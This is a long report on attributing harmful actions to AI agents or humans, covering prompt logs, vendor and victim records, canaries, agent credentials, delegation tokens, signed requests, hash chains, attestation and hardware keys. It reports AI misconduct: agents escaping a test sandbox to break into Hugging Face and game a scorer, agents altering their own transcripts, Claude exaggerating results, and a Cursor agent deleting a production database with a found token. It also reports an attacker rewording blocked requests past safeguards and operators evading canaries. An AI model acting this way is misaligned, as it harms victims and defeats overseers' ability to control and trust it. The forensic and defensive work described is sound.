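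Many of the prompts were short and vague. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) quotes "recon this", an instruction to gather information about a target. Claude then worked out much of the rest, including how to get in and which data to collect. According to VPNCentral's *Hackers Used Claude and Codex Agents in Real-World Exploitation*, the person provided targets, goals, credentials and prompts, Claude did most of the work, and Codex had a smaller part in research and in reviewing reports.

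Whether the person or the agent "decided" therefore depends on which decision is being classified. The attacker chose to attack particular companies, so in Gruber and Hilgert's scheme the attacks as a whole were directly instructed. The agents derived many of the individual commands from vague instructions, and the attacker, who seems to have lacked the necessary skills, might not have been able to choose them. An investigator who classified only the commands could make the agents look far more independent than they were. In the case of the deleted database, the investigator should likewise specify whether a classification applies to the deletion or to the broader task.

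The prompts also provided evidence of intent. The attacker repeatedly told the agents that the work was an authorised security test. Safeguards blocked only ten requests, nine in Claude and one in Codex, and the attacker usually reworded the blocked request in milder terms. Rewording a blocked request is good evidence of a human decision, since the person had a clear opportunity to stop. In another session, the attacker asked Claude to estimate how much ransom the stolen data might bring, which is hard to reconcile with an authorised test.

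As the false claims of authorisation show, a prompt is evidence of what someone told the agent, but that person may have been lying. For example, an employee who planned to blame the agent could write "be careful with the live database" in the chat and put the real order in a memory file.

The recovered folder also contained the work of two people. The Claude installation had belonged to a software developer, who used it to design websites. According to OALABS, an attack compromised the developer's server on February 2, 2026, and on February 16 the whole installation, including the developer's old sessions, was copied to a server the attacker controlled. The researchers separated the two users by putting the sessions in chronological order. Anyone who assumed one person had written all the prompts might have linked an innocent developer to the break-ins.

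The sessions also contained clues to the attacker's identity. Help Net Security reports that the attacker asked Claude to help edit a résumé that included a full name, location and education history, and later confirmed a home internet address to the agent. The résumé would have been risky to rely on alone, because the folder held another person's work, but the researchers also had the address and other corroborating details.

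Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, has collected many prompt logs from other attacks, which the attackers left on machines running Claude Code, Codex, Cursor or Gemini. These logs come only from people who failed to remove them, so they don't show how often such evidence survives when an operator expects an investigation.

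## Matching records held by victims, platforms and model vendors

An operator who expects an investigation can delete an agent's own records but usually can't reach those other companies hold. The server that received a harmful command has a log, and so does the model vendor, which hosts the language model the agent calls. *Who Owns This Agent?* points out that these records cover different parts of the same events, so investigators have to match them.

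| Who holds the records | What they cover | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| The victim, or the platform where the harm occurred | The harmful actions, and the accounts and network addresses they came from | Which model was involved, and whose agent it was |
| The model vendor | The input, output, time, session and account of each model call | What happened outside the call, including whether the framework ran the command |
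| The operator's machine | Both the model's output and the commands that the framework ran | Anything the operator deleted or changed |

In the database example, the company already knows whose account to ask about. If the vendor's log shows that the model returned the deletion command at 3:12:05, and the database server's log shows that the command arrived at 3:12:06, then the agent very probably ran it. The company can draw this conclusion even if the employee has since wiped the laptop. It needs both logs, because a model can return a command that the framework never runs.

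The vendor's log may also expose a hand-edited memory file. If the framework had loaded the order the employee added at 2:30 and removed at 4:00, that text would still be in the input the vendor received at 3:12. The log wouldn't show who typed it, though, and vendors don't keep these logs forever.

An outside victim has a harder time matching records, because the attack traffic may not show which vendor to ask. The vendor has no reason to single out one session among millions. Investigators can link the attack to a session using legal requests and records from several companies, but they have to do this separately for each incident.

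### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's internal systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, attributed the break-in to an autonomous agent system, but Hugging Face didn't know which model the agents used or who was running them.

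The disclosure cites many thousands of actions from a swarm of short-lived sandboxes (isolated computing environments), and software that appeared to be built on an agent framework for security research. The framework was the more specific clue. The actions that Hugging Face later recovered averaged fewer than three a minute over four and a half days. A conventional attack script could easily go faster, and a team of people working in shifts might match that rate.

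How the attacker dealt with failure was probably more informative than its average speed. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the actions failed, but together they steadily opened a way in. The agent also made every destructive request to the cloud service as a dry run, which simulates an action without carrying it out. A simple script wouldn't adapt this way, although a patient person could.

Account names and network addresses would have pointed to people who had no part in the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents used Hugging Face users' login tokens, which they had found exposed on the internet. They also launched much of the attack from a hijacked application run by a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company.

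Hugging Face nevertheless got its best evidence from the hijacked application, where its staff recovered some of the agents' logs while stopping the intrusion. They used the logs to write a detailed timeline, which Hugging Face published on July 27. The security technologist Bruce Schneier quotes its summary in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The staff reconstructed about 17,600 actions, grouped them into about 6,280 clusters and compared them with Hugging Face's own platform logs. They used an AI model to decipher most of the material the agents had encrypted. They had to run the model on their own machines because commercial vendors' safeguards blocked requests containing real attack commands.

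### How OpenAI and Hugging Face made the connection

OpenAI had records of its agents' activity throughout, but didn't connect them with the break-in. On July 17 it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, a security alert led its staff to investigate unusual activity in its research systems. They traced the activity to the hacking test and found that the agents had been storing files in someone else's account on an outside service.

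On July 20, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among those files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them in response to the break-in. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) describes this as the moment OpenAI realised the two incidents were the same. By then, the attacker had gone unidentified for about a week.

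The credentials alone suggested a common source but didn't prove it, because two unrelated attackers can steal the same password. OpenAI reported only that the credentials made a common source possible. Hugging Face then reported that its own investigation had found the same storage account and the hostname (network name) of an internal OpenAI server. Together, these findings made a coincidence unlikely.

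The credentials and the storage account connected the two investigations, but the hostname was especially useful because it pointed to OpenAI without any help from OpenAI's records. Hugging Face may therefore have had a clue to its owner before July 20. OpenAI's report doesn't specify when Hugging Face found the hostname, or whether anyone there had recognised it as OpenAI's.

Once OpenAI knew that its agents were involved, it still had to work out which agent had taken each step. Many research workloads had used the same credential to reach the server, which supplied software packages to agents during tests, so an entry under that credential wouldn't be enough by itself to identify the agent. The same problem arises when an employee and an agent share an account.

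OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads on July 5 and 6, after an earlier compromise of the server. The agents then found ways to use the server without logging in, which left even less to identify them by. Shared credentials would have forced investigators to tell the agents apart by other means, such as matching a request's content to an agent's transcript, though OpenAI doesn't say that the credentials delayed its investigation.

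### What the transcripts added

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behaviour. They had about 1,300 transcripts, which included the models' reasoning, and a copy of a message board that the agents had improvised on the package server, with more than 70,000 messages and files.

METR concluded from the transcripts that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Hugging Face had instead inferred from the agents' actions that they wanted to steal the solutions to the test. Many agents were already confident that their tasks were impossible, in which case there would have been no solution to steal. Searching Hugging Face for files about the test fits either motive, so it would have been hard to tell the two apart from Hugging Face's records.

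The transcripts also gave much better evidence about who had decided on the attack. OpenAI had instructed the agents to exploit a test program through one specified vulnerability and warned them that other approaches would fail. It had not asked them to attack Hugging Face, so under Gruber and Hilgert's scheme, the agents initiated the attack.

It is harder to say which agents made the decision. Roughly 1,200 used the message board, and about 700 joined the attack. The agents sent one another requests and assignments, which METR thinks they may have treated as instructions. One agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. An agent that broke into a server at another's request was carrying out the other agent's decision, so its transcript might suggest that it was following orders. An investigator would have to trace the request back through several agents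 to establish that no person had started it.

This evidence came from OpenAI, whose own systems were under investigation. OpenAI stated that it had not redacted the transcripts, and METR saw no sign that it had. To check for missing transcripts, METR picked 100 board messages at random and looked in them for the action that wrote each message. It estimated that the transcripts covered slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the board. METR also found that agents had altered small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, although OpenAI reports that no tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see.

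The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents. METR caught several mistakes in the model's analysis, including a draft chart that left out a large amount of data, and expects it missed others. METR noticed no lies in the analysis but wasn't confident it would have detected any.

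### Clock error and missing logs

Investigators usually match records by time, but two companies' clocks may differ. Suppose the database server recorded the deletion at 3:12:06, and the vendor's log shows the model returning the command at 3:12:09. The agent can't have run the command before the model returned it, so either the clocks differ or somebody else deleted the database first.

Earlier commands can help settle this. Suppose the agent ran ten harmless queries that afternoon. If the vendor's timestamp for each was about three seconds later than the server's, as it was for the deletion, the clocks probably disagree and the deletion fits the pattern. If the vendor's timestamps were a second earlier than the server's, the agent probably tried to delete a database that was already gone.

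Some records have no exact times to compare. The transcripts that METR received gave approximate start and end times for each agent's run but no times for individual actions. METR estimated the missing times and checked its method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 tool calls. A check of that size would probably reveal an error that affected every transcript, but could easily miss one that affected only a few. When many agents are doing similar things at once, an error of a minute could lead investigators to attribute an action to the wrong agent.

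Two timelines can also differ because they date different events. Hugging Face's reconstruction of the agents' activity begins at 02:28 UTC on July 9, but OpenAI says the agents first ran code on the hijacked application at 08:30. Six hours would be a very large clock error for professionally run servers. Hugging Face also counted submissions to the application, so its timeline may begin with attempts that came before the first success.

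A missing record is stronger evidence when the log is more complete. Suppose investigators suspect that a person, rather than one of the known agents, wrote a message on the agents' board, and they search the transcripts without finding an agent writing it. If the transcripts are 90% complete, the search would find nothing about 10% of the time if an agent wrote the message, and every time if a person did. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.1, which lowers the probability that an agent wrote it from 50% to about 9%.

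But this calculation assumes that gaps are random, and they often aren't. METR attributes some of the missing activity to resets of the agents' computing environments, and some transcripts seem to stop early. If the disputed message dates from one of those gaps, finding no match means very little.

A vendor may also have no matching record because it has deleted older logs, or because the agent used another account or another vendor. Before treating a missing entry as evidence that the agent didn't act, the investigator should confirm that the vendor's log contains other calls from the same agent around the same time. Even then, a deleted entry can look the same as one that never existed, unless the log has a safeguard such as a hash chain, which links each entry to the one before.

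### Anthropic's estimate of the human and agent shares

A vendor can sometimes discover an attack from its own records, as Anthropic did in the case described in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025). Anthropic concluded that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code in a campaign against roughly thirty targets.

Anthropic had access to both the operators' prompts and the model's responses, so it could estimate how much of the work each had done. It put the AI's share at 80% to 90%, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six critical points in each campaign, for example to approve the move from gathering information to attacking, or to choose which stolen data to keep.

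The percentage is a much better measure of execution than of decisions. Like the attacker who typed "recon this", a person could send five messages while an agent makes 95 tool calls, and still have chosen the target, approved the break-in and selected the data.

Critics in the security industry objected that the report contained no indicators of compromise, such as the network addresses or files involved, which other organisations could have compared with their own logs. Anthropic also didn't publish the evidence that connected the group to China, or explain how it had calculated the percentages. Outsiders therefore couldn't match its account to victims' records, whereas OpenAI and Hugging Face had been able to match their records with each other's.

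Victims' records would also have helped to check Claude's claims about what it had done. Anthropic reported that Claude sometimes exaggerated its results, for example by claiming to have obtained credentials that didn't work. A vendor's log contains such a claim whether or not it is true, and the company under attack may be the only one that can check it.

### Planting content for the vendor to find

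OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their records partly by luck, because OpenAI asked about credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced. In *Who Owns This Agent?*, Chocron and colleagues propose creating such a connection deliberately by planting distinctive content called a canary.

Suppose an agent is running an email scam. An investigator replies as one of the victims and mentions an invented booking reference. When the agent reads the email, its framework sends the text to the model, so the reference enters the model vendor's log. The investigator then gives each vendor that might host the model the reference and the approximate time the agent read it. Each vendor searches only the sessions active around that time, and identifies any matching session and the account behind it.

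Only an authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, could request a search. The vendor would run the search internally, so the investigator would see nothing from unrelated customers' sessions. The vendor would keep the request secret from the operator.

An exact string works well for matching records if the operator isn't trying to avoid detection. The researchers recovered every code they placed in a conversation or in a server response during a hacking exercise. But some frameworks shorten or clean up content before the model receives it, so a code's location affects whether it gets through. In one test, a filter removed identifiers that looked like tracking data. Codes in filenames still reached the model 90% of the time, compared with 24% for codes in a web page's hidden metadata.

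An operator can defeat exact-string matching by having software reword everything the agent reads. To handle this, the researchers use a combination of properties that should survive rewording, such as the topic of a message, its tone or the layout of a page. In their tests on conversations, the investigator secretly picks some properties from a list of 30, which allows 142,506 combinations of five, and works them into the messages. A small classifier then checks each session for the chosen properties, and the vendor reports a match if enough of them are present.

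The researchers tested this on web pages, synthetic conversations and hacking exercises. The table shows results with five planted properties. In "targeted rewriting", the operator knows the full list of possible properties but not which five the investigator chose, and tries to replace every property on the list.

| Setting | Properties needed for a match | Detected with no evasion | Detected after general rewording | Detected after targeted rewriting | False positive rate |
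|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 4 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 3 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking exercises | 4 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

These detection rates may be too optimistic for real cases. The marked web pages and hacking sessions were longer than the unmarked ones, which gave the classifier more text in which to find the properties. The false positive rate for hacking exercises comes from only 150 sessions.

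Even a low false positive rate can produce many false matches, because the vendor may have to search many sessions. If 10,000 conversations were active at the time, a rate of 1.5% would produce about 150 false matches. The researchers also tested a stricter rule that required six of nine planted properties, which had a false positive rate of 0.2% and detected 79% of marked conversations. In the same search, it would produce about 20 false matches, so any one match would have only about a 4% chance of being the right session.

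The investigator could narrow the list by planting a new random set of properties and repeating the search. If the errors were independent, the second search would usually eliminate all 20 false matches, although the chance of detecting the right session both times would fall to 62%. The errors might not be independent, however, because a long conversation that happens to contain many of the properties could match both times.

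Evasion also hinders the operator. An operator who knew the stricter rule could avoid detection by discarding every conversation with at least six properties from the full list, but this would discard 84% of unmarked conversations, leaving a scammer with few people to talk to. Rewriting can also remove details that an agent needs. In the hacking exercises, an agent solved 46% of the challenges when the researchers planted nothing, but only 17% or 9% after targeted rewriting, depending on how many properties they had planted.

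The computation needed for a search depends on how many sessions were active in the time window, not on the size of the vendor's whole archive. In tests on collections of 2,000 to 13,000 documents, the time taken to search for exact strings rose in proportion to the number of documents. Searching for properties takes more computation because a classifier has to process every session. An investigator who is unsure of the time because of clock error must ask for a wider window, which adds computation and produces more false matches.

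The method assumes that the investigator can get content to the agent. This is fairly easy if the agent answers emails or calls. If it chooses its own targets, the investigator must predict where it will go next and plant something there. The vendor must also cooperate, keep its logs for long enough and search them honestly. An operator who runs a model on private hardware sends no requests to a vendor, so the vendor has no log to search.

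Hugging Face might not have needed to plant a canary, because the researchers' definition includes any sufficiently long text that the agent has read and that is unique within the search window. Hugging Face could have sent vendors a stolen credential that it had already cancelled and asked them to search for it in their logs from July 11 to 13. This might have identified OpenAI sooner, but only if OpenAI had searched the logs of its internal tests as well as those of its customers' accounts.

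Even a correct match identifies only an account, not who decided on the harmful action. The account's owner may have ordered the action, known nothing about it, or had the account's key stolen. The matching session can help distinguish these cases because it contains the messages the model received before it acted. However, as in the operator's transcript, a message labelled "user" may have come from another agent.

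## Separate credentials, signatures and hardware attestation

The records of vendors and victims often link an action only to an account, which may have several users. A company can prevent some of this confusion by giving the agent its own credentials and requiring a digital signature on important actions. A program signs a message with a private key, which is a long secret number. Anyone with the matching public key can check that exactly that message was signed with the private key, but can't use the public key to sign anything new. Forging a signature without the private key is practically impossible, so when a signature leads to the wrong party, it is nearly always because someone else had the key or the company had recorded the wrong owner for it.

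### An account for the agent

The simplest measure is to give the agent a separate account. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, warns in *AGENTSEC03-BP02 Separate agent and human user permission* that if agents reuse people's credentials, nobody can tell the agents' actions from the people's in the audit log. It advises companies to create a separate role, meaning an identity with its own permissions, for each type of agent. Both the role's name and a tag should identify it as an agent's. The tag is missing from many log entries, so AWS tells investigators to search mainly by name.

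If the company in the database example had done this, the log entry for the deletion would name the agent's role and not the employee. The entry might still not show which agent acted. AWS advises against using one account for several agents, and OpenAI's investigators had to deal with a credential that many research workloads shared. When one agent takes on another's role, AWS recommends including the first agent's identifier in the session name so the log shows the connection.

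AWS also recommends a rule that stops agents from taking on human roles. For attribution, the company also needs to stop people from taking on agent roles. Otherwise, an administrator could switch to the agent's role and delete the database, and the log would record the deletion as the agent's.

Some audit trails name both the agent and the person it acted for. Datadog's *Track Agentic Usage in Your Organization* describes one for the AI agents that the monitoring company offers its customers. Many entries record the agent, any user who authorised the action, and a mode. The mode is "interactive" if a user was present and approved the action, and "autonomous" if a system trigger started it with no user involved. "Autonomous" describes only the trigger, so in a similar system the employee's weekly deletion might carry that label even though the employee had ordered the task.

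Datadog's chat agent leaves these details only when someone uses its full page, not the smaller panel inside other pages. Actions by other companies' agents look the same as any other use of an access key. An entry that doesn't mention an agent is therefore poor evidence that a person acted.

Even complete log entries can mislead an investigator who searches the wrong field. When a Datadog agent acts for someone, the log records the agent's details in the "user" field and the person's in a separate "delegator" field. Searching only the "user" field for that person would miss everything the agent did on their behalf.

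On GitHub, an agent can work through an account that the site marks as a bot. Activity from that account is better evidence of the agent's involvement than a credit line in a commit message, which anyone can type, or the commit's author name, which comes from a setting on the programmer's own computer. Using the bot account requires its credentials, but as on Moltbook, a person who has them can act through the account as easily as the agent can.

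### Credentials in the wrong hands

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, using a credential that nobody had meant it to use. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* reports that the agent, Cursor running on Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a private area for testing code. When its credentials didn't work, it searched unrelated files and found an access token, a string of characters that proves a program has permission. The token worked at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider, and the agent used a single command to delete the database and the backups stored with it.

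PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, told reporters that the company had created the token only to add and remove custom domains. Crane said Railway gave no warning that the token had "blanket authority", including the power to delete storage, according to heise online's *AI agent deletes data*. Particle.news' *Claude-Powered Agent Wipes PocketOS Production Database and Backups* reports that Railway later restored the data from off-site backups.

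If Railway's log had identified only the token, it would not have shown whether the agent or a member of staff had used it. Giving the agent its own account wouldn't have changed this, because Cursor could still have read the file and sent that token. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains that such tokens "do not prove identity", since any person or program that obtains one can use it. People often leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs.

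The token is even weaker evidence about who decided on the deletion. Brinsa points out in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (2026) that the agent broke PocketOS's written safety rules but stayed within the access that the token gave it. Railway's server accepted the command because the token was valid, which doesn't show that anyone at PocketOS wanted the deletion. Crane's account suggests that the agent initiated it. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) blames a misinterpreted task, which would be closer to the agent deriving the action from an ambiguous instruction. The session transcript would best show which description is right. The agent's "confession", a list of the principles it had violated, adds little because the agent wrote it after the event.

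The opposite mistake happens when a person uses the agent's credentials. On a shared laptop, the employee could copy the agent's key from its settings and run the deletion by hand, and the log would attribute it to the agent. Suppose that 99% of the agent's actions carry its key, and that 1% of the employee's actions carry that key by accident. Finding the agent's key on a command then gives a likelihood ratio of 99 in favour of the agent having issued it. But an employee who wanted to frame the agent would use its key every time, which brings the ratio down to about 1.

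A stolen copy of the key creates the same problem for both of them. One defence is Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), which ties a token to a private key. The program must sign a short statement with that key for each request, so the token alone is useless. If Railway had required this, Cursor would have needed the private key as well as the token it found in a file. That would have helped only if the agent couldn't use the key. An agent running under the employee's login may be able to read it, and even if the key is locked inside the laptop's security chip, the agent may still be able to sign with it through the chip.

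A company can get attribution wrong at enrolment, when it records who owns each key. If an administrator registers the agent's key under an employee's name, every signature the agent makes will verify as the employee's. An investigator can't detect this error from the signatures alone, and so also needs to check who registered the key, when, and how they confirmed its owner.

### Tokens that name the person and the agent

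When an agent works for someone, a useful token would identify both of them. The technical standard for this is Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops standards for the internet. It distinguishes impersonation from delegation. Under impersonation, the agent receives a token that identifies only the employee, and a server that receives it can't tell the two apart. Under delegation, the token identifies the employee and adds an "act" field, short for "actor", that identifies the agent:

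```
{
  "sub": "employee@example.com",
  "act": { "sub": "coding-agent@example.com" }
}
```

To get such a token, the agent's framework sends two tokens to an authorisation server, one for the employee and one for the agent. The server checks them and can then issue a new token naming both. If the framework sends only the employee's token, any token it receives will leave the agent out. The server can also issue a token that doesn't name both parties, even when it receives both tokens. A company's logs may therefore fail to distinguish agents from people even if its systems support the standard.

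The "act" field can also contain a history of actors. If the employee's main agent passes work to a second agent, the token can name the second agent as the current actor, with the main agent nested inside. This could help an investigator trace a deletion back through several agents. However, the standard treats earlier actors as "informational only", and servers must ignore them when deciding whether to allow a request. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* that the standard has no common rules for preserving or checking the chain as it passes between systems, so a company could receive a token with a plausible history and have no reliable way to confirm it.

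The field may not show whether the actor is software. In an example from the standard, the actor is an address beginning with "admin", which could belong to a person or a program. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) notes that there is no consistent way to classify actors and proposes one. Until such a convention is widely used, investigators have to look up each name in the company's own records.

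A delegation token shows that the authorisation server let the agent use some of the employee's access for a limited time. It usually doesn't record what the employee asked for. If the token permits "database administration" for an hour, it will be identical whether the agent repairs the database or deletes it. NIST describes newer methods for limiting a token to a particular operation. A token that permits only "delete customer database" would be much better evidence that somebody had considered the deletion, provided that a person had approved that permission rather than the agent obtaining it automatically.

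### Signed web requests

Delegation tokens work best when the agent and the server belong to organisations that already have an arrangement. A website that receives requests from an unknown agent has no such arrangement. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) proposes Web Bot Auth for this situation. The company that provides the agent publishes a public key at a web address. The agent signs each request with the matching private key and includes the key's address. The website fetches the public key, or uses a saved copy, and checks the signature.

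This could help an outside victim who doesn't know which company's records to request. If Hugging Face had received signed requests in July 2026, the address might have led it to OpenAI immediately. But agents breaking into a system have little reason to sign anything, and Meunier and Major designed the method for honest agents to identify themselves to websites. They also warn that an unsigned request isn't evidence of anything, since most requests from people and programs have no signature.

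A valid signature proves only that someone with a key published at that address signed the covered parts of the message. It doesn't identify the agent's operator or show that anyone authorised the request. Meunier and Major advise against keys that identify individual people, to protect privacy. If all of a provider's customers share one key, the victim would still have to ask the provider whose agent it was. An agent and the remote browser it controls may each sign the same request, but the two signatures don't show that one party authorised the other.

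The signature may cover as little as the website's domain name, leaving out the requested page, the type of action and the contents. Suppose the employee's agent signs a harmless request this way at 9:00, and the signature is valid for 24 hours, the longest period that Meunier and Major recommend. Someone who captures the signature could attach it to a deletion request to the same website at 3:12 that afternoon, and it would still pass the check. To prevent this, the agent can also sign the type of request, the full address and a hash of the contents (a short string calculated from them). The website can also require a one-time number to detect a repeated request.

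If the provider discovers that someone has stolen its key, it can remove the key from its published list. Websites with a saved copy of the list will keep accepting the stolen key until they refresh that copy. An investigator therefore needs to know when the theft happened, when the provider removed the key and when the website last fetched the list.

Meunier and Major forbid using a shared secret instead of a key pair. If the agent and the website both held the secret, the website could produce the agent's signature itself. With a key pair, the website can check signatures but can't create them, so a signed request is useful evidence even if the website's owner is a party to the dispute. But the owner has to keep the original request, signature and public key, because a log entry reading "signature valid" is easy to fake.

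### The state of the standards

Most of this work is unfinished. IETF drafts expire after six months unless someone updates or replaces them. *OAuth 2.0 Extension* (Dissanayaka and Senarath, 2025) proposed that users consent to a particular named agent, but the draft has lapsed. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) explains how to apply existing standards to agents. According to IETF records, a working group has taken up this proposal and replaced it with its own draft.

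| Proposal | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | Tokens that name a person and an actor | Published standard ("Proposed Standard") |
| Dissanayaka and Senarath | User consent to a named agent | Expired on 26 February 2026 |
| McGuinness | A consistent way to describe actors | Individual draft from April 2026, with an expiry date of 1 November |
| Prasad and colleagues | Chains of actors that others can verify | Individual draft from June 2026, with an expiry date of 17 December |
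| Kasselman and colleagues | Existing standards applied to agents | Replaced by a working group's draft |
| Meunier and Major | Signed web requests | Working group draft from 1 September 2026, with an expiry date of 5 March 2027 |

NIST is also at an early stage. In February 2026, it published a concept paper on identifying agents and controlling their access. Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that the concept paper received over 600 formal responses. A project to demonstrate the methods in practice was still being planned in November. NIST published final guidelines on a related topic, protecting access tokens, in September (NIST, 2026).

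### Hash chains

Signed tokens and requests don't protect the agent's own log, which the employee may be able to edit. A hash chain can make later edits visible. A hash function turns any text into a short string, the hash, and even a one-letter change to the text produces a completely different hash. In a hash chain, the program calculates each entry's hash from the entry itself and the hash before it:

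hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is entry number i, hᵢ is its hash, H is the hash function, and ‖ joins two pieces of text end to end. The chain starts from a fixed value, h₀. Every hash therefore depends on all the entries up to that point.

Suppose the agent's log has three entries: the employee's request at 3:09 to repair the update, the update's failure at 3:12:04, and the agent's proposal at 3:12:06 to delete the database. If the employee later rewrites the first entry, an investigator who recalculates the chain will get values for h₁, h₂ and h₃ that don't match the stored hashes.

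The employee could hide the edit by recalculating the later hashes too, which takes a fraction of a second. To prevent that, someone else has to hold a copy of the latest hash. If the framework sends that hash at 3:15 to a separate company server that the employee can't change, editing the log on Wednesday will produce a mismatch, but editing it at 3:14 won't. The longer the interval between copies, the longer a person has to rewrite recent entries without leaving evidence.

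The copy also helps date the entries. The times in the log come from the laptop's clock, which the employee may be able to change. But if the company's server received h₃ at 3:15 by its own clock, all three entries must have existed by then. If the framework had also included a random number that the server sent at 3:10, any of the three entries after that number must have been written between 3:10 and 3:15.

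A hash chain can't show that an entry was true when the program wrote it. If the log falsely records at 3:09 that the employee asked for a deletion, the chain protects that entry as well as it would a true one. It also can't reveal an event the program never recorded, such as the employee's temporary edit to a memory file at 2:30. An unbroken chain is good evidence that nobody has altered the log since the last outside copy, but the investigator still has to find out what software wrote the entries.

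### Remote attestation

Remote attestation checks what software a distant machine is running. RFC 9334, the IETF's 2023 description of how it works, separates three main roles. The device produces evidence about itself, a verifier compares that evidence with known good values, and the relying party uses the result to decide whether to trust the device. In the database example, the device could be the machine that runs the agent, the verifier a service in the company's security department, and the relying party the database server.

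The evidence consists mainly of measurements, which are hashes of software. As the machine starts, it hashes each program before running it and adds the result to a protected register in a security chip. The register works like a hash chain, so software that loads later can't remove an earlier measurement. To check the machine, the verifier sends a random number. The chip signs the number and the measurements with a key that should never leave the chip. The random number stops the machine from reusing an old answer, and a certificate from the manufacturer shows that the key belongs to a genuine chip.

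If the measurements match the approved version of the agent framework, the verifier reports this to the database server, which can then accept commands from that machine. This makes false log entries harder to create. If the approved framework records a "user" message only when a logged-in person sends one, the employee would have to change the framework to fake a message, and that would change its hash. The chip can also block use of the agent's private key unless the approved software is running, so the employee couldn't copy the key and use it to run the deletion by hand.

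Hardware attestation covers only what the machine measures. Many laptops measure the software that starts the operating system, but not each application or the text files that an agent loads later. An employee could therefore add an instruction to a memory file without changing the attestation result. Attestation also describes the software as it was when it loaded, so it can miss an attacker who takes control of the program afterwards. And approved software can contain faults. The OpenAI agents that had tested ways to run one command while appearing to run another would be a problem for any log, even if the company had approved that version of the framework.

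The language model usually runs on the vendor's machines, which the employee's security chip can't measure. To confirm which model proposed deleting the database, the company would need separate evidence from the vendor. That evidence still wouldn't explain why the model proposed it. NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) asked for views on whether companies should tie an agent's identity to particular hardware and how they would enforce it. NIST's August blog post notes that many people expect cloud machines to make better use of hardware security, but that agents will continue to run on local computers.

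In 2025, researchers with physical access to servers extracted secrets from the secure processors that some attestation systems rely on. Intel and AMD replied that their products' protections don't cover such physical attacks. An operator who owns the machine also has physical access, so attestation is more convincing when an independent company houses the hardware.

### Keys that require a person

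A program that runs under the employee's login can use most of the employee's credentials, but it can't press a physical button. Hardware security keys rely on this. At enrolment, the device creates a private key and gives the server the matching public key. When the server needs approval, it sends a random value, which the device signs only after someone touches it. Some devices also require a fingerprint or PIN. The signed response records whether someone touched the device and whether the device verified the user.

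If a device doesn't require a fingerprint or PIN, anyone could have touched it. A record that the device verified its user is stronger evidence, but it typically doesn't show whether the person used a fingerprint or a PIN, which a colleague might know. The fingerprint stays on the device, so if two people enrolled their fingers, the server receives the same confirmation from both. A program can also imitate a security key and report a touch that never happened, so at enrolment the company should require proof from the manufacturer that the device is genuine.

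A touch on a hardware key at sign-in, like other multi-factor checks, is weak evidence about what happened later. The company can instead ask for a touch before each dangerous action and have the key sign a value calculated from the exact command and a random number. The signature then shows that someone approved that command, not just the session.

Most security keys have no screen, so the employee has to trust what the laptop displays. An agent or attacker that controls the display could show "restart the server" while asking the key to sign the deletion. An attacker could also wait until the employee expects to touch the key for some other reason. A separate device, such as a phone, that displays the actual command makes this kind of deception harder.

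Even a clear display doesn't help if the employee has stopped reading. NIST compares frequent requests from agents with a known attack in which criminals send one login request after another until the victim accepts. The time between the request and the approval can help show whether the employee read the request. At 240 words a minute, a 40-word explanation takes ten seconds to read, so an employee who approved it after one second almost certainly hadn't read it all. An employee who approved it after ten seconds may have read it, or may have been paying attention to something else.

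McConvey (2026), in *Agents are going rogue, and it's up to the identity sector*, reports that several organisations are building ways for people to approve agents' actions. One is FIDO, the industry association behind the main standards for security keys. FIDO is also looking at credentials for agents that would be tied to their users' identities. NIST describes this work as in its early phases.

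### One deletion with all five measures

Suppose the company had used all of these methods on the Tuesday when it lost its database. At 3:09, the employee asks the agent to repair the update, and the update fails at 3:12:04. Two seconds later, the agent proposes deleting the database and making a new one. Somebody touches the employee's security key and passes its fingerprint check at 3:12:14. The agent signs the command, and the database server runs it at 3:12:15.

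| Measure | What the evidence shows | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own account | The command came with the agent's credentials | Whether the agent or somebody else used them |
| Delegation token and signed request | The agent had permission to act for the employee, and nobody changed the signed command on its way to the server | Whether the employee wanted the database deleted |
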